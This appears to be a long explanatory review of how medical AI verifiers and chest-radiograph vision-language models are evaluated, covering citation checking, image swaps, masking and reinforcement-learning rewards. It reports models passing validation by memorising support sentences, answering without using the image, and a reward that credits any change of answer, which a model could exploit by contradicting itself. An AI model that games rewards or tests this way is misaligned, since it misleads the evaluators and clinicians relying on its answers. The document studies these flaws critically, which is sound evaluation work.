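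### How the retrieved citations got their labels

None of the AI systems in the revised Aachen study cited sources, so Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues added citations to the AI-written statements. Before any training, they had set aside 2,878 of their 14,391 Radiopaedia articles. For each statement, they searched the 749 sentences about the chest in those set-aside articles and used the two top-ranked sentences as the citation. They ranked the sentences with BM25, a standard search formula that scores texts by the words they share with the query, in this case the statement, and gives rare words more weight.

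A citation counts as supporting if at least one of its two sentences is on a list of known support for the claimed finding state. A sentence is on the list only if both of BRACE's language model judges assigned it to that state, so a sentence that only one judge assigned counts as unsupporting. The held-out articles yielded 12 listed sentences, covering 6 of the 14 finding states. A claim about any of the other 8 states therefore can't have a supporting citation.

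The 2,642 statements from ReXErr, rewritten as plain claims, fall into four groups.

| | Citation supports the claim | Citation does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Report agrees with the claim | 401 | 1,444 |
| Report disagrees | 205 | 592 |

The 1,444 statements in the top right make up 78% of the statements that agree with the report, so the search mostly failed to find support for true claims. Other search methods also mostly failed. On the constructed test examples, the group tried four retrieval set-ups, including a neural one, and found a supporting sentence for 34 to 335 of 1,201 true claims.

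The test is also narrower than it looks, because its 2,642 statements share at most 14 different citations. Each plain claim has one of only 14 wordings, and BM25 returns the same sentences for the same query.

### Accepting true claims with irrelevant citations

The group used the same threshold as before, at which each verifier accepts 90% of the supported MIMIC-CXR examples. The table shows the share of the 1,444 true claims with unsupporting citations that each verifier accepted, where a correct verifier would accept none.

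| Verifiers | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 language models without further training | 0.830 | 0.775 to 0.911 |
| 6 public verifiers | not reported | 0.598 to 0.997 |
| 11 trained with BRACE | 0.169 | 0.000 to 0.388 |
| Qwen3-8B before fine-tuning | 0.878 | |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning with BRACE | 0.123 | |

The language models' 0.830 happens to equal the average share of contradicted statements accepted by the verifiers trained without contradicted examples, but the two groups fail in opposite ways. The language models reject most claims that contradict the report (they accepted between 22.6% and 38.3% of the contradicted ReXErr statements), yet they usually accept a true claim even when its citation is irrelevant.

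The citation does affect the language models' scores somewhat. For each finding in a report, the group compared the supported example with one that paired the same claim with evidence that didn't support it. The language models scored the supported example higher in 63% to 83% of these pairs, compared with at least 99.4% for the BRACE-trained verifiers. A bad citation tends to lower a language model's score, but often not enough to push it below the threshold.

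The prompt explicitly required both agreement with the report and backing from the citation for a statement to count as supported. But the models had to answer Yes or No at once, without working through the two conditions, and the score was the probability of Yes relative to No at the first word of the answer. A model that first wrote down what the citation establishes might well do better. The group leaves that experiment to future work.

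Size alone doesn't seem to help. The five models range from 8 billion to 284 billion parameters, and even the best accepted more than three quarters of these claims. But all five are open-weight models, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest closed models when they can reason before answering.

A legal benchmark gives some reason for optimism about stronger models. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested language models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The best models correctly classified up to 97% of the claims as supported, refuted or not found in the decision. Missing support was still harder to detect than direct contradiction. The legal task is easier in one respect, because it has no second document like the patient's report, which can make a claim look well founded even when the cited text doesn't support it.

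That second document probably explains the public verifiers' results. They check a claim against a single document, so the group had to join the report and the citation into one text. The report alone can then support the claim, and a public verifier that accepts it is arguably working as its developers intended. This does not explain the language models' results, because their prompt stated both conditions.

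The most informative comparison is within Qwen3-8B, which received the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. The share of true claims with unsupporting citations that it accepted fell from 87.8% to 12.3%. On the constructed MIMIC-CXR examples without supporting evidence, where neither judge had found any support in the sentences, the share fell from 50.6% to 0.3%. Patient pair accuracy rose slightly, from 0.905 to 0.927, so learning to use the citation did not make the model worse at using the report. Evidently, an 8-billion-parameter model can check both inputs even when it has to answer immediately, if it has been trained on examples in which both matter.

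The 16.9% average for all 11 BRACE-trained verifiers is less impressive than it looks, because a verifier that rejects nearly everything gets a low accepted share without having to check the evidence. Four of the verifiers, Longformer-base and three training runs of ModernBERT-large, rejected most statements with a retrieved citation, including those that both the report and the citation supported. The other seven, including the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, accepted most of the fully supported statements.

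A high AUROC on these statements proves little about the report. Treat the 401 fully supported statements as positives and the other 2,241 as negatives. A perfect citation checker with no access to the report would rank every positive above the 2,036 negatives with an unsupporting citation and tie with the 205 others, so

AUROC = (2,036 + 0.5 × 205) / 2,241 = 0.954.

The version of Qwen3-8B trained without contradicted examples, which makes almost no use of the report, scored 0.953. A perfect report checker with no access to the citation or to which claims tend to have support would get only

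AUROC = (797 + 0.5 × 1,444) / 2,241 = 0.678,

because it ties on the 1,444 true claims with bad citations. The measure rewards citation checking far more than report checking here, simply because the search so often failed to find support.

### Support sentences learned by heart

The four verifiers that rejected good retrieved citations handled unfamiliar text poorly, and other verifiers in the study handled it much worse. The training set with at most four Radiopaedia sentences per finding state has only 30 distinct support sentences across about 11,000 supported and contradicted examples, so each sentence recurs hundreds of times on average. A model can do very well on such data by memorizing the 30 sentences.

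The 11 verifiers trained this way seem to have done roughly that. They accepted between 0% and 30.2% of the supported examples when the group replaced the familiar sentences with support from the held-out articles, and between 2.1% and 69.7% when the replacements were unseen sentences that a language model had written in the style of a reference text.

Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem, because the standard test sets use the same support sentences as the training data, attached to new patients. On those sets, each verifier's AUROC was within 0.05 of that of the same model trained with BRACE. Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher with the four-sentence pools than with BRACE (0.994 against 0.992 on MIMIC-CXR). All 11 verifiers also passed the removal and random-swap tests.

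The most striking case is ModernBERT-large, which was trained on the four-sentence pools. It had an AUROC of 0.898 with support sentences from the held-out articles, but it accepted none of the supported examples that cited them. Both results are possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose familiar support scores around 0.95, which puts the threshold at 0.9. If unfamiliar support scores 0.3 and irrelevant text 0.05, the verifier ranks almost every pair correctly but still rejects every claim.

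The verifier would accept many of these claims at a lower threshold. But the evaluator needs labelled examples of the new evidence to find that threshold, and a deployed verifier would receive new evidence all the time. The share of claims accepted at a threshold fixed in advance is closer to what a hospital would experience.

BRACE addresses this problem by varying the support text used in training, and including written sentences in that text helped a good deal. The 11 BRACE-trained verifiers accepted 80.5% to 90.1% of the supported examples with unseen written sentences, but 13.7% to 70.9% of those with sentences from the held-out articles.

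Before training the 11 verifiers, the group set a criterion for handling unseen evidence that required an accepted share of at least 50% and a patient pair accuracy of at least 0.80. All 11 met it on the written sentences, but only four did on the article sentences. The written sentences are the easier test because the model that wrote them also wrote the training sentences, so their style is familiar. The held-out articles are closer to what a real citation would contain.

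### What two radiologists accepted as support

Some of those rejections may have been correct. The labels assume that the sentences on the list support their finding states, but language-model judges drew up that list. To test it, the two radiologists who had checked the report labels, with eight and six years of experience, each read 328 sentence-finding pairs. Without seeing the labels or sources, they decided whether each sentence supports the claim that the finding is present, the claim that it is absent, or neither.

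The radiologists gave the same answer for 71.9% of the combinations (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.569). In 89 of their 92 disagreements, one saw support for a state and the other saw none, so they almost never disagreed about which state a sentence supports. They disagreed about whether a general sentence about a disease counts as evidence, and a better language model can't resolve that without a clearer definition. The two judges together agreed with each radiologist about as often as the radiologists agreed with each other.

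Both radiologists confirmed 75.3% of the 150 written sentences but only 18.9% of the 43 Radiopaedia combinations in the pools of four, probably because the texts had different purposes. The group had asked the writing model for sentences that describe a finding as present or absent on a chest radiograph, whereas Radiopaedia's articles explain diseases. Each radiologist confirmed about half of the 12 support sentences from the held-out articles, but they agreed on only two.

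This weakens the results that depend on the Radiopaedia sentences. When a BRACE-trained verifier rejects a claim that cites one of the ten unconfirmed held-out sentences, at least one radiologist might reject it too. On the two confirmed sentences, 7 of the 11 BRACE-trained verifiers met the criterion for unseen evidence, compared with 4 on the full set of 12. With only two sentences, this mostly shows how little good test material there was. The written sentences give stronger evidence of memorisation, because both radiologists confirmed three quarters of those they read, and some verifiers trained on the small pools still rejected nearly all of them.

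In the test with retrieved citations, 606 statements had a supporting citation, but their support came from only two sentences. Neither sentence was confirmed by both radiologists. Counting only confirmed support leaves no supported statements, so the test can't show whether a verifier would accept a good retrieved citation.

The test can still show whether a verifier rejects a bad citation. The group reset each verifier's threshold using only confirmed support and rechecked the 1,444 true claims with unsupporting citations. The BRACE-trained verifiers accepted between 0% and 38.7% of them, and the language models accepted between 58.7% and 90.4%. The gap therefore doesn't depend on the doubtful support sentences, although the lowest acceptance rate among the language models is noticeably lower than before.

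With only confirmed support, verifiers with higher patient pair accuracy still tended to accept fewer contradicted statements. The correlation across the 43 verifiers was −0.746 (based on 92 contradicted statements), compared with −0.829 with all the support (based on 472).

### When the evidence field is empty

Most of the BRACE-trained verifiers reject claims with irrelevant citations but usually accept claims with no citation, which have no support. When the evidence field of the MIMIC-CXR examples contained irrelevant text, all 11 verifiers accepted less than 1% of the examples. When the evidence was removed from the supported examples, 8 of the 11 accepted between 76.1% and 92.2%.

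All eight still passed the removal test, because it requires only a fall in AUROC. BRACE builds four examples for a patient with a normal heart. On these, a verifier could check both inputs perfectly when it has them but rely on the report when the evidence field is empty.

| Example | Claim | Label | Score with evidence | Score without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | cardiomegaly is absent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
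| Contradicted | cardiomegaly is present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupporting evidence | cardiomegaly is present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupporting evidence | cardiomegaly is absent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the evidence, the AUROC is 1. Without it, the supported example ties with the last one and beats the other two, so

AUROC = (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.833.

With the evidence field empty, the verifier still gives the supported example a score of 1 and accepts it. The test counts this as a pass because the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.833. But the AUROC falls only because the last example, which the verifier used to reject for its poor citation, now also scores 1. An evaluator who measured the share of examples accepted at a fixed threshold would see the problem.

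Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the training data, in which every example has evidence. The models never had to learn what an empty evidence field means, so their response to one is more or less accidental. Three training runs of ModernBERT-large, which used the same examples and differed only in the random seed, support this explanation. When the evidence was removed, two of the runs rejected most supported examples and the third accepted most of them. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B also rejected supported examples without evidence.

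The proposed fix is to add training examples with no evidence and a negative label. This would probably work, but it would also make evidence removal a less informative test, because a verifier can learn to reject an empty evidence field as a special case. A developer could get the same protection from a line of code that rejects any claim without a citation before the model runs. Either way, the evaluator would have to rely on tests that put real text in the field.

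*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that, in fact-checking generally, what a verifier can learn from a dataset's "not enough information" label depends on how the dataset's builders constructed the insufficient evidence. In BRACE, this evidence always consists of real sentences that fail to support the claim, and the verifiers learned to recognise such sentences.

Missing information can mislead larger models too. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four language models to check whether the internet standards cited in an answer were still in force. The models received the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, and in some runs also a line from a record of which documents had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half the links from that record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as in force.

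GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the documents alone, but only 9 with the incomplete record. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 23 to 1. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models, but also caused some false alarms. The models had the information they needed, but a gap in the record was enough to make them pass answers they would otherwise have flagged.

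### A verifier with an explicit state for missing evidence

Another approach is to set fixed rules in advance for what missing evidence means. *Evidence-Bound Reasoning* (Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova, October 2026) does this for claims about glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. Its evidence is measurements from the patient's own MRI scans, whereas the Aachen study used general reference text.

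Software computes 1,728 measurements for each patient, 144 for every combination of four scan types and three tumour regions. The system then labels each measurement by comparing it with those of 611 reference patients from the University of Pennsylvania. Values in the lowest quarter of the reference group are labelled LOW, those in the highest quarter HIGH, and the rest MODERATE. If a measurement doesn't exist, for instance because the patient's tumour lacks that region, the system labels it MISSING and never fills the gap with a zero or a typical value.

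Every labelled measurement becomes a record with its own Evidence ID, which a claim must cite. For the claim that a contrast-enhanced scan shows high heterogeneity in the enhancing part of the tumour, the verifier looks up the cited record and checks that it belongs to this patient, comes from that scan type and region, describes heterogeneity and has the label HIGH. If the label is MISSING, the claim fails the last check like any other mismatch. The verifier can't accept a claim just because it sounds medically plausible, and it can report several errors in the same claim.

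The researchers applied the system to 331 patients from other hospitals. For each patient, they kept the five records that most influenced a separate model. That model predicts whether the tumour has MGMT promoter methylation, a chemical change relevant to how well a common chemotherapy drug works. Of the 1,655 records kept, 45 were MISSING.

For the main test, Miteva and Nisheva-Pavlova built 6,620 structured claims. A quarter were correct, and the rest contained one to three deliberate errors. There were nine kinds of error, including the wrong tumour region, the wrong label and an unsupported statement about causes. The verifier identified the exact set of errors in every claim.

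Each error changed a field that one of the rules compares with the record, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds. It shows that the software works as specified, which is also how the researchers interpret it. The nine kinds of error don't include citing another patient's record or a record that doesn't exist, although the verifier has rules for both. The results also don't include a separate figure for claims that cite a MISSING record, so the test provides little evidence about the feature of most interest here.

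Real explanations are written in prose, which must be converted into structured claims before the verifier can check them. In a small pilot, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly converted all 72 claims in 24 short texts, and the verifier then reached the expected verdict on all 24 texts. The researchers had written the texts themselves in a regular format, so the pilot is only a first check that the language model and the verifier work together. In free-form text, a language model could assign the wrong region or drop a qualification, and the verifier would then apply its rules to a claim that the text didn't make.

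Another experiment tested whether the verifier depends on the quality of the prediction model. The researchers simulated predictions with AUROCs falling from 0.899 to 0.500, and the verifier's score stayed at 100%. This was guaranteed because the verifier's rules never use the true methylation status. They check whether a claim reports the model's output correctly, even if that output is wrong. The real prediction model was hardly better than guessing on the new patients, with an AUROC of 0.543.

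A claim can also match its record exactly and still mislead, because LOW and HIGH are relative to the reference hospital. The researchers recalculated the cut-offs from the new patients' own measurements and counted how often the labels stayed the same. Median agreement was 91.8% for tumour shape but only 25.2% for image intensity, which varies with the scanner and processing. Intensity measurements made up more than a fifth of the 1,655 records. A claim of "high intensity" can therefore pass every rule even though the label would often change with a different reference group.

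## Chest radiograph models given another patient's image

When a model answers questions about a radiograph, the image is the evidence, so no citation is needed. The image is also the case, because the model receives nothing else about the patient. The Aachen study needed separate tests for the citation and the patient, because a verifier could use one and overlook the other. With radiographs, swapping in another patient's image changes the evidence and the case together while the claim stays the same.

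The evaluator still has to choose which other patient's image to use. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) first swapped in images from patients with the same finding state (present or absent) as the original. After the June version of the paper, they added swaps with patients in the opposite state, which were far more informative.

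### Eight systems and three kinds of question

Five of the eight systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B are general-purpose models, and MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B are medical ones. The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters. Two controls receive the question without the image: DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, and MedGemma-27B, which can process images but gets none here. The eighth system receives only the image. It uses a simple classifier for each finding, applied to the output of RAD-DINO, an image encoder for radiographs.

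All eight models have public weights. The June version also included GPT-5, but the revised analysis needs token probabilities and a fixed set-up for every run, so the group left out closed models.

The main set has 2,548 yes-or-no questions about 1,608 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR. It combines three sources.

| Source | Question | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
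|---|---|---|---|
| MS-CXR | Is this finding present? (A radiologist has drawn a box around it) | 452 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Is this finding present? | 650 | 750 |
| ReXErr | Does this report sentence describe the image accurately? | 120 | 576 |

The swap results use the 1,852 questions in the first two rows. The group repeated the swaps on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a Stanford dataset.

### When an unchanged answer is right

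Suppose a model is asked whether each of ten patients' radiographs shows a pleural effusion, and it correctly answers "yes" each time. In a same-label swap, the evaluator replaces each radiograph with that of another patient who also has an effusion. The question is about the image shown, so "yes" is still correct. A model that reads every image perfectly and a model that always answers "yes" would both keep all their answers.

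In an opposite-label swap, the new patient has no effusion, so "yes" is now wrong. Only this swap distinguishes the perfect reader from the model that always answers "yes", because the perfect reader changes all ten answers and the model still changes none.

The June version mistakenly treated the 18% to 25% of correct answers that changed under a same-label swap as the part that depended on the image. By that measure, a perfect reader would have scored 0%, because it would give the same correct answer for both images. The revised version states that an answer can depend on the image and still stay the same under a same-label swap.

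All the measures start from the answers a model got right with the original image:

unrelated-image answer rate = correct answers that stay the same under a same-label swap / all correct answers

opposite-label flip rate = correct answers that change under an opposite-label swap / all correct answers

swap specificity premium = opposite-label flip rate − (1 − unrelated-image answer rate)

The premium is the share of answers that change when the finding state changes, minus the share that change when only the patient does.

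The other measures concern location. The evaluator covers the radiologist's box with a black rectangle, and in a separate run covers an equal area elsewhere. Every boxed finding is present, so the correct answer is always "yes" in both runs.

causal grounding rate = correct answers that change when the marked region is covered / all correct answers

irrelevant-mask stability = correct answers that stay the same when an equal area elsewhere is covered / all correct answers

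grounding specificity premium = causal grounding rate − (1 − irrelevant-mask stability)

For the ten patients with an effusion, the results might look like this.

| Change to the image | Still "yes" | Now "no" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-label swap | 8 | 2 | unrelated-image answer rate 8/10 = 80% |
| Opposite-label swap | 5 | 5 | opposite-label flip rate 5/10 = 50% |
| Marked region covered | 7 | 3 | causal grounding rate 3/10 = 30% |
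| Equal area elsewhere covered | 9 | 1 | irrelevant-mask stability 9/10 = 90% |

The swap specificity premium is 50 − 20 = 30 points, and the grounding specificity premium is 30 − 10 = 20 points. A second model that changed five answers under either swap would also have a flip rate of 50%, but its swap specificity premium would be 50 − 50 = 0, because its answers would change with the image regardless of the finding.

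The swap premium also equals the model's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, measured on the replacement radiographs. The ten questions come with twenty replacements, ten with an effusion and ten without. The first model is right on eight of the ten with an effusion (a sensitivity of 80%) and five of the ten without (a specificity of 50%), so its premium is 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3. A model that gives the same answer to a question whichever radiograph comes with it therefore gets exactly 0, however unbalanced the original questions are.

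This measure is very similar to patient pair accuracy. If the two replacement radiographs for each question are treated as a pair, patient pair accuracy is (1 + premium) / 2, so a premium of 30 points corresponds to an accuracy of 0.65.

### Which systems used the image

Lotfinia and colleagues sorted the systems by a rule they fixed before running the opposite-label swap. A system uses the image if its swap premium is positive and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. It ignores the image if no answer changes under either swap. Any other system is unstable.

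| System | Accuracy (%) | Opposite-label flip rate (%) | Causal grounding rate (%) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 53.6 | 29.8 | uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 48.4 | 17.5 | uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 53.5 | 33.5 | uses image |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 72.2 (no ReXErr questions) | 59.5 | 6.3 | uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 15.0 | 40.0 (25 answers) | unstable |
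| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B, question only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, question only | 40.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | ignores image |

As a control, MedGemma-27B answered without any image and scored 55.3%. Two of the five vision-language models scored lower with an image. Always answering "no" would score 52.0%, so this comparison reflects those two models' weakness at least as much as the control's ability. On the MS-CXR questions, where the correct answer is always "yes", the control scored 91.8%, higher than even Gemma-4-26B. The control answered "yes" to 92.6% of all questions about findings. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, where the correct answers are mixed, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% that always answering "no" would have scored.

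A fairer comparison uses only questions whose answer depends on the image and measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on "yes" questions and the accuracy on "no" questions. A system that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On this comparison, the control scored 53.0% and the four systems that use the image scored between 57.4% and 66.0%, so the image helped all four, but not by much.

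LLaVA-Med-7B does receive the image, since its prompts were 578 tokens longer with one than without, but it output "yes" for every radiograph. The group ran a converted copy of the model and didn't compare it with the original release, so a conversion fault could be the cause.

Mistral-Small-4-119B had a swap premium of 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 3.9. Some of its answers changed with the image, but they changed almost as often when the new patient had the same finding state as when the state differed. The four systems that use the image had premiums of 22.7 to 41.8 points, equivalent to patient pair accuracies of 0.61 to 0.71. The BRACE-trained text verifiers reached an accuracy of about 0.9, but they worked from a radiologist's written description, which is surely easier than reading the image.

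When the image was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label, these four systems repeated about half of their originally correct answers, all of which were now wrong. The test is harsh because it starts only from correct answers. In many of these cases, the model's default answer happened to match the original patient, and the same default is wrong for the new one.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model recognised the finding. The two patients can also differ in other findings, position and medical devices, so the model may be relying on something else, such as a chest tube. A text verifier tested on pairs of patients could have the same problem.

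On the CheXpert questions, which come from Stanford, every system stayed in the same category. Gemma-4-26B had a premium of 34.7 points, MedGemma-1.5-4B 30.8 and Qwen3-VL-32B 26.3. The question-only MedGemma-27B scored 47.1%, below the 52.9% for always answering "no", so any advantage its guesses had on the Boston questions did not carry over.

### Covering the finding

Covering the marked region changed between 6.3% and 33.5% of correct answers in the four systems that use the image. Some of these changes could be reactions to the black rectangle itself, which ordinary radiographs don't contain, and the second rectangle measures how many.

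It changed 0.9% to 9.8% of the answers when placed in the corner farthest from the finding, and 2.8% to 15.3% when placed at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest, where the grounding specificity premium was 1.9 to 9.7 points smaller. The corner is probably too easy a comparison because it may contain little besides shoulder or background, while the mirrored position can be too hard if the disease affects both lungs. The premium was positive for all four systems in both positions.

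Mistral-Small-4-119B has the highest causal grounding rate in the table, 40%, but that rate is based on only 25 correct answers. Covering the finding changed 10 of them and covering the matched area elsewhere changed 12, which shows why the comparison is necessary.

A system can use the image and still have a low causal grounding rate. The RAD-DINO classifiers had the lowest rate of the four (6.3%) but the highest swap premium (41.8 points). They presumably draw on features spread across the whole radiograph, so removing one rectangle rarely takes out enough of them. They also had an advantage in the swaps, because the images used to fit them included most of the replacement radiographs.

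The rates for single findings vary a lot. For an enlarged heart, covering the box changed 48.0% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers and 3.0% of Qwen3-VL-32B's. The highest rate among the systems that use the image was 69.7%, for MedGemma-1.5-4B on pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs). That rate is hard to interpret because edema is usually diffuse, and two radiologists who checked samples of the boxes each rated at most one edema box per sample as covering the finding's main location.

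In the revised version, Gemma-4-26B's average confidence is 97.9% on correct answers that changed when the finding was covered and 99.7% on its other correct answers. The June version gave these figures as 97.5% and 45.6%, and reported for several models that confidence indicated which answers depended on the image. The earlier gap was apparently an artefact of counting the probability of "yes" as confidence. The second group included correct "no" answers, for which that probability should be low.

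### Radiologists on the same questions

Two board-certified radiologists read 200 of the radiographs, 100 with the finding in question and 100 without. One was right on 86.0% and the other on 82.0%. The eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, significantly below both. Most of the gap came from false positives, which the systems that use the image produced for 40% to 49% of the patients without the finding. The comparison isn't quite equal because the radiologists saw sharper images (512 pixels across instead of 224).

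The June version had reported a more alarming result, that a text-only model was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist. That comparison used 80 patients who all had the finding, so false alarms could not lower a model's score. Three radiologists have now read this set and scored between 58.8% and 81.3%. MedGemma-27B scored 83.8% without the image, and LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering "yes" every time.

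The radiologists also read the images with the finding covered. One changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other 13.3%, while the three vision-language models that use the image changed 20.5% to 27.7%. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image when the rectangle hid what they needed, which an expert can often do. On the 50 images whose box one radiologist had rated as accurate, the radiologists' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%, while the models' rates ranged from 18.9% to 35.9%. A rate of 25% therefore isn't a fault in itself, and there is no obvious target for a good model.

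### What training does to image use

Many medical models are trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards the correct answers a model generates. A correct answer gets the same reward whether the model guessed it from the wording of the question or examined the image carefully. Accuracy might therefore rise while use of the image falls.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) tested this with three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first had no medical training, the second was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the third was trained on medical questions with images. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, which included radiographs, several kinds of scan and microscope slides. Each version was given every question with its real image, a plain grey image and a "shuffled" image, which the paper describes as another image picked at random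 from the same benchmark.

Training with images raised accuracy on the real images from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with the shuffled image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Training on text alone left both figures about the same (56.2% and 50.0%). Zafar and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can improve accuracy while making answers depend less on the image, and that about 60% of the image-trained model's answers ignore the image.

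That last claim is too strong, because a random swap mixes same-label and opposite-label swaps in unknown proportions. If the question is whether a liver is normal and the new image also shows a normal liver, the answer should stay the same. The accuracy gain is also only 9 questions out of 400.

The best evidence for the group's conclusion comes from PMC-VQA, the benchmark where the untrained model depended on the image most. Shuffling the images reduced that model's accuracy from 50% to 25%, but reduced the image-trained model's accuracy only from 57% to 44%. On the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD, the measures conflict. The image-trained model changed fewer answers than the untrained one (29% against 43%) but lost more accuracy (17 points against 9). When its answers changed, they more often went from right to wrong, as they should if the real image was helping.

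The most quoted odd result is that the text-trained model scored higher on PathVQA, the microscope benchmark, with the wrong images (65%) than with the right ones (56%). This may well be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better.

### Rewarding a change of answer

If the reward ignores the image, one remedy is to change the reward. Zafar, Murali and colleagues did this in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (July 2026) with a model called CORAL, also built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each training question, they searched for a very similar image with a different correct answer, and they collected 5,778 such pairs. The model earned 1 point for answering the original question correctly and another 0.5 if its answer changed when the similar image replaced the original.

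On the same 400 test questions, CORAL's accuracy was 63.3%, 6.7 points higher than the untrained model's (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). The share of questions it got wrong with the real image but right with a shuffled one fell from 14.0% to 6.0%. But CORAL kept its answer under shuffling 69.8% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the untrained model, even though it had been rewarded in training for changing its answers. The group reports this as an unfavourable result.

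The published rates are enough to work out where the accuracy came from. The table gives counts out of 400 questions.

| Model | Right with real image | Right with both | Right only with real | Right only with shuffled | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 226 | 119 | 107 | 56 | 193 |
| Trained on text | 225 | 117 | 108 | 66 | 200 |
| Trained with images | 235 | 142 | 93 | 53 | 159 |
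| CORAL | 253 | 163 | 90 | 24 | 121 |

CORAL got 27 more questions right than the untrained model. The number it answered correctly with either the real image or another patient's rose by 44, while the number it answered correctly only with the real image fell by 17. So the whole gain came from answers that didn't need the real image. The model trained with images showed a smaller version of the same pattern, with a rise of 23 and a fall of 14.

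The two papers disagree about what the shuffled image is. The July paper describes it as the original image cut into small squares and rearranged, while the March paper describes it as a different image. At least one description is probably wrong, because both papers report the same results for the three older models, apart from rounding. If the July description is correct, the shuffled image keeps some local detail, so an answer that is correct with both the original and the shuffled image may still depend partly on the image.

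CORAL's gain is also hard to attribute to the new reward, because the comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions without it. Three of the four test benchmarks also supplied training pairs, so ordinary training on similar questions could explain much of the improvement.

One weakness of the reward is that it credits any change of answer, right or wrong. BRACE's contradicted examples come with a correct decision for each patient, so a verifier can't gain by changing its answer at random. The July paper also doesn't state whether the similar image's "different answer" is to the same question. Some pairs have a similarity score of 1.00, so a few may be the same image with two different questions. The model would then earn the extra half point for contradicting itself.

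### What a blank image measures

All three studies also tested models with the image removed, as a visual counterpart to evidence removal. The usual interpretation is that a model that loses more accuracy depends more on the image. The July study allows a simple check on this because it removed the image in two ways, by replacing it with a plain grey picture and by providing no picture. Neither gives the model any information about the patient, so a model that responds only to information should do equally well on both.

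| Model | Real image (%) | Grey image (%) | No image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5 | 43.5 | 34.5 |
| Trained on text | 56.3 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| Trained with images | 58.8 | 46.3 | 54.8 |
| CORAL | 63.3 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Only CORAL comes close to that. Replacing the image with a grey one lowered the untrained model's score by 13.0 points and the score of the model trained with images by 12.5, so by this measure the two depend on the image about equally. Removing the image altogether lowered their scores by 22.0 and 4.0 points, which would mean the untrained model depends on it far more. A good part of each drop must reflect how the model handles an unusual input.

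Lotfinia and colleagues found a starker form of the same problem. Besides sending no image, they showed the models an image of random noise and a photograph of a cat. With either picture, every vision-language model except LLaVA-Med-7B answered "no" whenever it answered a question about a finding. That answer is reasonable, since neither picture shows the finding, but it makes accuracy depend only on how many correct answers are "no". A model that always answers "no" scores 0% on the MS-CXR questions and 53.6% on the MIMIC-CXR questions, and neither score measures how well it reads a radiograph.

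Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 87.1% of its correct answers under these conditions because it answers "no" to almost everything. The three vision-language models that use the image kept 25.1% to 41.3%. Here the removal test happens to lead to the same conclusion as the swaps, but it would penalise any model that uses the image well and whose default answer is the common one.

Refusals also make the results of these tests hard to interpret. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, gave four models 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, first with the right images and then with blank ones. The difficulty remains even though those models are now dated.

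| Model | Real image (%) | Blank image (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 55.3 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.0 | 79.5 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8 | 77.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 83.7 | 81.3 | 2.4 |

Felizzi and colleagues take GPT-4o's large drop as the strongest sign that a model relies on the image, though they note that much of the drop came from refusals to answer. Refusing is the right response when the image is missing, but it shows that the model detected the missing image, which is a different skill from reading an electrocardiogram.

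The small drops are just as ambiguous. Exam questions come with a patient history, and one described a 73-year-old's slowly growing brown lesion in enough detail to suggest the diagnosis. A model can answer that question correctly without the photograph and still use the photograph when it has one. The high scores do show that many of these questions don't require the image, so accuracy on them is poor evidence of skill with images. The models' explanations are more worrying. Given a blank image in place of a chest radiograph, GPT-5-mini described the regular spacing of round shadows and correctly identified them as electrodes.

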